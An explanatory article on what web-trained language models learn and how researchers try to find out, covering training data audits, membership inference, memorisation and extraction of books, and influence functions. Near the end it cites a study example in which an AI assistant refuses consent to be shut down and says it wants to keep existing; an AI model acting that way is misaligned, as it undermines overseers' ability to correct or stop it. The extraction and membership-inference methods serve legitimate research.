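# What models trained on the web have learned, and where they err: the limits of finding out

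## Why is a model trained on the web called a black box?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next word, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this step. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers start with random weights, and an automatic procedure then adjusts them using an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web, so nobody chooses the final values.

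Engineers call a device a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot say what happens in between. The name is slightly odd for a language model, since anyone with a copy can read every weight in it. But because of how training works, nobody has a list of what the model learned, and without one it is hard to predict where the model will go wrong.

### How web pages become weights

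*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the fullest public records of the process. It describes every stage of building a family of language models, and the data and code are public too. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages with no English. About 15% remained, or 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies, near-copies and boilerplate cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, and the developers dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Nobody could read 9.7 billion pages, so the classifier scored them by their resemblance to a sample of chatbot conversations and plain-language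 explanations.

The resulting training set had 5.9 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, either a word or part of one. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, and academic PDFs and program code made up most of the rest.

Training on this material is called pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The training program then computes a loss, a single number that is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that really came next. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

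loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose a half-trained model meets the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", with one token per word and these invented probabilities:

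| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Cost (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| capital | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The six losses add up to about 14.3, so the average loss is 2.39. If further training raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.30 to 0.90, the average falls to 2.20. It falls to the same value if the probability of "France" rises from 0.05 to 0.15 instead. The average loss therefore doesn't show whether the model has improved on a fact of geography or at guessing which country a writer is about to mention.

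After computing the loss, the program works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Then it takes the next batch of text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a large model goes through the prediction step trillions of times, and that researchers have little to do with the process once it is running. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing a tomato plant, where the gardener waters and weeds but has no idea how the plant works.

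### Matching images with captions

Models that connect pictures with language often learn from a different task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity of the two lists measures how well the image and caption match.

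Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and scores all N × N combinations of image and caption, of which only N are real. For each image, the scores of the N captions become probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the right caption. The same calculation is done for each caption over the N images, and the total loss is the average of the two directions. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step compares the real pairs with more than a billion wrong ones.

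Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the words of each caption, but found that it learned far more efficiently by matching captions to images. They note that papers have described closely related methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. The captions are a kind of label, but people wrote them for readers of web pages, and nobody listed what they should cover.

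### What labels would have settled

The older way to train an image model starts from such a list. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has about 1.28 million training photographs, which paid workers sorted into 1,000 categories. A classifier trained on it is meant to assign each photograph to the right category, so the list covers everything it should output. Developers test the classifier on labelled photographs held back from training to measure its error rate for each category and see which categories it mixes up.

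Labels do not make the inside of a classifier any clearer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to read the internals of networks, mentions image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Such a model gives the right label for a bad reason, and a test set in which fishermen are holding all the fish will never expose the problem. Still, if the classifier mislabels a fish photographed without a fisherman, everyone can agree that this is an error, because the label set defined the task.

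No such definition exists for a language model. It is trained to predict the next token, an objective that doesn't specify which facts, skills or values it should acquire. Developers can measure the loss on text held out of training, but that loss is an average over many tokens, in which "France" and "Paris" count equally. A low loss also doesn't require truth, because when most pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting that mistake.

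A model can learn tasks that its developers did not expect. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 8 million web documents, some of which contained English sentences next to their French translations. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that this is how GPT-2 learned to translate without being trained for translation, and adds that a model may have learned tasks that nobody has noticed yet. Similarly, CLIP learned to read text in images and to guess where a photograph was taken.

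People judge language models by their answers to questions or the code they write, but pretraining optimises next-token prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave people this task and found that they did consistently worse than models that were small even by 2022 standards. So a model can be superhuman at predicting tokens and mediocre at what its users want, and we can't tell from the loss where skill at prediction turns into skill at those other tasks.

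Even when developers specify the task, a low training loss doesn't show what the model has learned. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI tried to teach a model to add two numbers. The model memorised the sums it saw and failed on new ones. Burda and Edwards then accidentally left some of the runs going for days, and found that those models could add. A model that has memorised the answers can do as well on the training examples as one that has learned the rule, and only testing on new sums distinguishes them. Anyone can write new sums, but to test a model trained on a large part of the web, somebody first has to think of each thing worth testing.

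Developers have some control over what a model learns, because they can choose training data to improve its performance on specified tasks. Ettinger and colleagues chose their mixture of web topics by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing them on a set of benchmark tasks. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. When tested on somewhat larger models, it improved the average score, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. But these 54 tasks don't show what else a model learned from trillions of tokens.

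### What post-training adds

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. For Olmo 3, post-training had three steps and took about nine days on the developers' cluster, compared with roughly 47 days for everything before it. In the first step, the model trains on example conversations with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the response, as in the standard formula in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025). The second step uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts the model toward the better one. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when a program it writes passes its tests.

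In post-training, developers partly specify what they want, at least for the prompts they include. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of scientists, found that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. But post-training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, and it leaves no record of which earlier knowledge or habits it changed. The boundary between the stages has also become less clear. Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens that already mixed web pages with synthetic mathematics problems, instructions and reasoning traces from other models.

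### Secrecy, expertise and scale

"Black box" covers several obstacles that call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems. Companies and states keep their systems secret. Most people lack the training to read code. Machine learning at a useful scale is also opaque in itself, because it computes over thousands or millions of quantities at once, while people reason in a few steps with concepts they can name.

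Secrecy is an obstacle to understanding most leading models, but not Olmo 3, whose developers published the data, code, weights and intermediate versions. The researchers who study it are experts, but the way it computes still doesn't match human reasoning. Thomas Fel, who works on large vision models, told the Harvard Gazette in *‘A beautiful puzzle’* that he prefers the term "glass box" because all the weights are in plain view, and "we just don't know what it means yet". Researchers can also record the activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Quanta Magazine compares having both the weights and the activations to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that they are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

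Models are hard to understand partly because of their size, but even a small network can use a method people don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the sum passed twelve. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only afterwards. Large models are also hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

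The "yet" in Fel's remark is right, or at least nobody has shown it to be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists many unsolved problems and was written by people who expect to solve some of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that mathematics can establish when the assumptions behind such work hold, and explain how a network's mechanisms form during training. The view that every trained network has a description people can understand is still a working belief.

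### Four things "the model learned it" can mean

Much confusion about what models know comes from the verb "learned", which people use in different ways. Suppose someone says that a model learned which company released a little-known record. They may mean that a page naming the company was in the training data, or that the information is stored in the model and some calculation on its weights and activations would recover it. They may mean that the model can give the answer with the right prompt or after enough attempts. Or they may mean that the model uses the information in ordinary answers, such as when a user mentions the record in passing.

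What a model has learned can differ from what its training data contains. The model may retain nothing usable from a page it was trained on. It can also give the sum of two long numbers that never appear together in its training data, by working it out.

Researchers have tried to measure the gap between what a model has stored and what can be drawn out of it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 factual questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model and counted how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. One method used the model's output probabilities, and the other used a small classifier that reads its activations. The classifier ranked answers better in all three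 models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

The classifier may account for part of this result. It was trained on about 2,000 other questions and may have learned, for example, which names look plausible. The models were also small. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a model lacks a fact just because the fact never appears in its answers.

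Researchers have four kinds of evidence, and each bears most directly on a different claim. Training data, where they are available, can show that something was there to learn. Researchers can look for stored information in the model's internals, and changing an activation while the model writes can show whether a piece of information affects the answer. Tests show what a given set of prompts draws out, and their results apply to ordinary use only as far as the prompts resemble it. The fourth kind is the model's own report of what it has learned or how it reached an answer. This report is very easy to get, but the model generated it too, so it needs checking against the other three.

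## Can anyone know what was in the training data?

Training sets can be too large for anyone to read, although they are mostly ordinary text and so look like the easiest of the four kinds of evidence to use. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training set come to about 4.4 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly 150,000 years to finish. Alibaba reported about six times as many tokens, 36 trillion, for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

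The people who build a training set know it mostly through the rules they wrote to filter it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, needed at least two "stars" from other users, and no single word could make up more than 30% of a file. A question on the forum network Stack Exchange needed three votes and its answer five. A web page needed a score of at least 0.01811 from an automatic classifier, but the score doesn't show what the page is about or whether it is true.

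Developers also read samples of the data, which works well for finding anything common. But suppose one page in a million makes a particular false medical claim. Olmo 3's collection of 9.7 billion pages would contain about 9,700 such pages, but a random sample of 10,000 pages would have only about a 1% chance of including any. A search would find them quickly, but only if someone already knew which claim to look for.

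### What audits found in open datasets

Researchers have audited several public training sets. One of the earliest was C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which Google researchers made by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They also removed any page containing a word from a public list of obscene words. The filtering reduced about 1.1 billion English pages to 365 million.

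In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted where C4's pages came from and compared the finished set with less filtered versions. The largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of them were probably machine translations. Some older patents had also gone through scanning software that misspells or skips words. A model trained on C4 was therefore learning, in part, to imitate the output of other software. The pages also came disproportionately from the United States, where servers hosted 51.3% of a sample. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

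The list of obscene words removed much besides obscenity. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. A dialect classifier indicated that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, and if it treated swearing as a sign of dialect, it would exaggerate the gap. The people who chose the list did not have even a rough estimate of whose writing it would remove.

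C4 stayed in use after the audit. Google had published only the scripts for rebuilding it, and running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues put the finished dataset online along with two less filtered versions.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, applied the same tools to ten datasets with more than 35 terabytes of text. Their system goes through every document to count lengths, web domains or patterns such as phone numbers, and it searches an index for documents containing a given phrase. To find duplicates, it converts each document into a short code called a hash and looks for matching codes. About half the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. In C4, a string of ten question marks appeared 9 million times. They also found questions from well-known benchmarks in the data,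 which affects how to interpret models' scores on those benchmarks.

Their estimates of personal information come with a check on the method. For each dataset they looked at 100 random matches by hand to see how many were real:

| Dataset | Contents | Documents | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Phone matches that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 365 million | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 92% |
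| mC4-en | web pages | 3.9 billion | 201 million | 4 billion | 66% |
| The Pile | web pages, books, papers, code | 211 million | 19.8 million | 38 million | 65% |
| RedPajama | web pages, books, papers, code | 930 million | 35.2 million | 70.2 million | 94% |
| LAION-2B-en | image captions | 2.3 billion | 636,000 | 1 million | 7% |

The search pattern for phone numbers went wrong 93 times out of 100 on image captions, even though phone numbers have a fairly regular form. Toxic language has no regular form, so estimates of how much there is depend even more on the classifier or word list an auditor picks.

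These audits can improve later datasets. Elazar and colleagues did their audit while the Allen Institute was building Dolma, parts of which went into the data for OLMo 2. The audit revealed junk phrases in Dolma and bugs in the developers' own deduplication program, which they would otherwise have had little reason to doubt.

### The LAION datasets

Collections of images and captions are harder to audit, because the problem may be in the picture, in the caption or only in the combination. LAION, a non-profit organisation, publishes very large collections as lists of links to images on the web, each with its caption. For LAION-400M, it used CLIP to remove pairs that matched badly, but this filter can keep a degrading caption that fits its picture. Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined the filtered collection and found pornography, images and captions depicting rape,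 and racist slurs.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compared LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B-en and found that hateful content was more common in the larger one. LAION had analysed the images but not the captions. Even the number of duplicates depends on whether an auditor compares images or captions. Elazar and colleagues compared captions and counted 1.25 billion duplicates in LAION-2B-en, or 54% of the set. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) cites an audit of the images that found nearly 30% were duplicates.

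Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion images, for child sexual abuse material. Most American institutions cannot legally view such images, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, so researchers rely on perceptual hashing, in which a program computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with fingerprints of abuse images already known to the authorities. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The true number is probably higher. Fingerprints of known images miss new ones, and the team had checked only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B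 AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023, telling Fortune (2023) that it was acting "in an abundance of caution". It re-released LAION-5B the following year with thousands of links removed. But developers had already used the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and removing a link doesn't change the weights of a model trained on the linked image.

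### What developers disclose, and why they hold back

These audits were possible because somebody had published the data. For most leading models nobody has, and companies have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) scored companies that build large models on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added questions and companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Training data were among the subjects on which companies revealed least.

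The European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Companies that have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, and the deadline for models already on the market by then is August 2027. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks companies to name the main public datasets they used, describe other sources, such as licensed and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of crawled web domains by amount of content. A summary of C4 in this form would have listed Google's patent site, but it would not have revealed that many of the patents were machine translations, or that filtering with a word list had removed two-fifths of the documents in one dialect.

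Fully open models, by contrast, have public training data. Shi and colleagues needed a model with public data for pretraining, midtraining and post-training, and found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 qualified among the open families they considered. These models are useful for research, but no one can use them to find out which books or websites a commercial competitor used.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out how the dataset was built, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Competition is a believable motive, because a good mixture of data is expensive to find and easy to copy. The safety argument is weaker for ordinary web pages, though it has some force for material on weapons or hacking. Legal risk is a further incentive for secrecy, because training sets contain copyrighted text and personal details, and publishing them makes it easier for the people affected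 to find out and complain. LAION faced a scandal because outsiders could inspect its data. A company with the same images in a private dataset might never have heard about them.

Publishing the training data would not answer every question about it either. Elazar and colleagues point out that even if OpenAI or Google shared their data, it is unclear where anyone would start examining it. But an author who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular book could search the data for that book.

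### Guessing from the model's outputs

When the training data are secret, researchers can try to tell from a model's outputs whether a given document was in its training set. This is called membership inference. Researchers call the methods "attacks" because the field began with the privacy concern that a stranger could find out whose records a model had trained on.

The simplest method is the loss-threshold test. Training lowers a model's loss on the documents in its training set, so a document with an unusually low loss may have been one of them. The tester computes the model's loss on the document and guesses that the document was in the training set if the loss is below some threshold. This requires the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not reveal.

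The test is weak because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model, because thousands of pages carry the same wording. An odd poem may keep a high loss even if the model trained on it. Several refinements try to correct for this. One subtracts the loss that a different model gives to the same document. Another divides the loss by the document's compressed size, since predictable text compresses well. A third uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a model that has never seen a document will give a few of its words very low probability.

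Researchers usually grade these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training document as more likely to be in the training set than a randomly chosen document from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from the portion its makers held back. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub. For the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, the plain loss test scored 0.513 on the Pile as a whole, and the best of the five tests scored 0.558.

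Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a large model usually trains on each document about once, among hundreds of billions of tokens, so a single document barely changes the weights. When they tested models that had trained on the same data several times, the scores rose. The second is that documents outside the training set overlap in wording with documents inside it. In the held-back biomedical papers, 41% of all seven-token sequences also appeared somewhere in the training set, so a model can train on much of a document's wording even if the document itself was not in the training data.

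Earlier papers had reported much better results, often because they took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by comparing Wikipedia articles in the Pile with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The best test's score on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The test was mostly separating old articles from new ones, which mention different events and use different words. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that a classifier can score highly on such splits without using the model.

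Detection works slightly better on newer models. Shi and colleagues ran 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, after matching members and non-members for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier given only the words of the documents scored 0.50, so differences in vocabulary can't easily explain the results. The best methods averaged 0.68. One of these, the old compression test, scored 0.78 on midtraining data, where curated mathematics problems were especially easy to detect, but only 0.59 on pretraining data.

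### How far stronger attacks get

Perhaps the tests are just too crude. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that almost nobody could afford against a real commercial model. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the same pool of C4 documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 64 reference models and absent from the rest. This gives two sets of losses for the document, one from models that saw it and one from models that didn't. The attacker then takes the loss from the target model and computes

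score = p(this loss, if the model saw the document) / p(this loss, if it did not)

A score above 1 suggests that the document was in the training data. The score corrects for how easy or difficult a text is much better than a single threshold does, because each document has its own baseline.

The AUC still fell below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion. The attack did better on a model that had gone through its data ten times, reaching 0.797. Of the 1,000 documents it rated as the most likely members of one training set, 713 were members, whereas guessing would have found about 500. But many individual verdicts were close to random and could change when the researchers retrained the target with the documents in a different order.

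The models in this experiment were small, and their training was simpler than a commercial developer's. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to practice by repeating the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2's 1-billion-weight version. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so they had a nearly identical model to compare with the target, which no real investigator has.

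The AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767 when the twin was used for comparison. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of seen documents. A more elaborate score, with a separate threshold for each source, raised that to 31.4%. Tests that used the target model alone stayed within 0.07 of chance. The test detected most papers once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times.

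The results were far better for collections. Each document shifts the loss a little, and the random differences between documents average out as more are added. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had also found, in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, that membership inference works on language models only when the tester combines many documents. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a better position than the author of one blog post. It still needs similar articles that the model certainly never saw, and ideally a closely related model for comparison. If Banaei and colleagues had used the published model from just before midtraining instead of the twin, they would have needed 87 pairs rather than 13.

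### What a result supports

A positive result for one document is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an investigator uses the test that detects 3.8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members on 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data. It will flag about 4 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members, so more than two-thirds of its positive results will be false. The more elaborate version would do much better, flagging about 31 members and 9 non-members, but it requires the twin. A positive result for a whole collection can be good evidence that the model trained on it or on close copies, provided the comparison documents are truly comparable.

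A negative result is weak evidence that a document was absent from the training data. A test that detects 4 in 100 of the documents a model trained on misses the other 96, so the result will usually be negative whether or not the document was there. Small edits also defeat the tests. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in passages from the training set, the tests nearly always classified the passages as unseen. Someone who wants to show that a model did not train on a document needs the training data, or at least a trustworthy search of it.

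Correctly identifying a passage as training data doesn't show how much of it the model retained. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 passages that their attack had correctly identified and tested whether the model would continue each one from its first 50 tokens. They estimated that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the rest of even the easiest passage.

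## Does knowing the data tell us what the model learned?

Anyone can search Olmo 3's training data, but the model can't have kept all of it, because its weights are far too small to hold that much text.

### How much text fits in a model

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization by compression. A program can use a model's predictions to write a text in fewer bits, because a token the model gives probability p needs only about −log₂ p bits. If the predictions shorten a text, the model holds some information about it. But a model also predicts ordinary text well because it has learned grammar or arithmetic, so they trained small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by storing them.

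Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, each token takes 11 bits to write down, and the string takes 704. Suppose training raises the probability of every correct token to one half. The string then takes 64 bits, so the model must hold the other 640. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the total is

bits memorised = N × S × log₂ V − bits needed with the trained model

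The models memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, although each weight took up 16 bits of storage. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues estimate that this text takes up about 7 terabytes on disk, but at four characters per token it would be nearer 60 terabytes as plain text. Either way, the data are thousands of times larger than the model's capacity. Divided evenly, that capacity is one bit for every 520 tokens, enough to answer one yes-or-no question about a page of text.

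The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is uncertain, and probably too high for web text. It was measured on models that had at most 20 million weights and saw the same strings repeatedly. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate fell from about 2 bits per weight to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) gives only 0.5 to 1 bit, also for random sequences. A lower capacity would make it even harder for a model to store its training text.

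When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely on patterns that many passages share. With enough training data and no duplicates, the models completed training passages correctly about as often as passages they had never seen. So a model that completes a passage correctly has not necessarily stored it.

### Which texts a model keeps

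A model retains some of its training data better than the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models, trained on the Pile, the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. Their sample included many repeated passages. Larger models reproduced more of the sample, and passages that occurred more often in the data were easier to extract. Models also reproduced more when given longer prompts. The largest, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens and 65% from 450.

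GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the sample, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so guessing explains only a small part of the result.

From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the 6-billion-weight model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. That is about 8 gigabytes of text, three times what the model could hold at 3.6 bits per weight. The two figures are compatible because the 1% includes every copy of a repeated text, such as a software licence, but the model needs to store only one, and predictable text takes few bits to store.

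However, repetition poorly predicts whether a model will memorise any single passage. In T5, a family of models trained on C4, passages that occurred 138 to 158 times were more often memorised than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times. Carlini and colleagues found that the first group was mostly blank space. They also tested OPT models, which Meta had trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. Without OPT's training data, they couldn't tell whether deduplication or the different mixture of text was responsible.

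What a model memorises also depends on how much data it is trained on and when a passage appears in training. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose developers inserted chosen passages into the pretraining data. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the passages less than models trained on 100 billion, and models could forget passages that appeared only early in training. To predict what a model memorised, a researcher would therefore need to know the order of the data as well as the documents in it.

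Books show how much the outcome can vary. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, used the first 50 as a prompt and computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so even a model that gave every correct token 90% would reach only about 0.5%. All three models in this table trained on Books3:

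| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*: share extractable with probability of at least 1% | The same, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*: share extractable with probability of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% or less | 0.34% |

Someone with a full copy of Books3 would find both novels in it but could not tell that Llama 3.1 70B had stored *Harry Potter* almost whole. Given only the novel's first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the book. Yet it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, so an average over the collection would have hidden the near-complete copy. Websites quote *Harry Potter* far more often than the other novel, which probably explains part of the difference in how much of each book the model stored. Model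 size explains little of the gap between the two Llama models.

Failing to extract a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that tests requiring an exact match also miss copies with trivial differences.

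### Tracing an answer to its sources

Most of a model's answers don't copy any document, so we learn little about their origin by looking for matching text in the training data. The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for each document in a large training set would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

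The calculation starts from the finished model, an answer of interest and one training passage:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the answer. For each weight, this gives the change in the loss if the weight rises slightly.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training passage in the same way. Training on the passage pushes the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient.
3. Adjust that push for the rest of the training data. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as each pair of weights changes. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would spoil predictions on many other passages and leaves more room for movements that hardly affect them.
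4. Multiply the adjusted push by the gradient from the first step.

As a formula:

influence on the answer's loss = −(answer gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (passage gradient)

Dividing this by the number of training passages gives an estimate of how much the loss on the answer would change if the data contained one more copy of the passage. A negative value means the passage makes the answer more probable. The estimate for removing a copy is the same number with the sign reversed.

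A model with a single weight illustrates the approximation. Suppose the weight is a guess at a number, the loss is half the squared error, and the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best guess is the average, 3. If a second 6 is added, the gradient for that example is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1. With four training examples, the formula therefore predicts that the guess will rise by 3/4, to 3.75. Retraining gives 3.6. The prediction is too high because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from the current weight, though in this example the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

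The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, treated each layer as independent of the others and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. The method, called EK-FAC, still needs a gradient for every passage searched, so researchers use it on only a sample of the training data.

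In one example, an AI assistant refuses consent to be shut down and says that it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages included one on Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another on Israeli coalition politics. These had little in common with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer called Hal talks with a crew about to leave it. The next described a man close to death in a desert. A search for the words of the answer would probably have missed both.

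Grosse and colleagues found that influence was generally spread over many training passages. This is evidence that models don't typically answer by splicing together a few stored texts, though the researchers searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and may have missed more influential passages.

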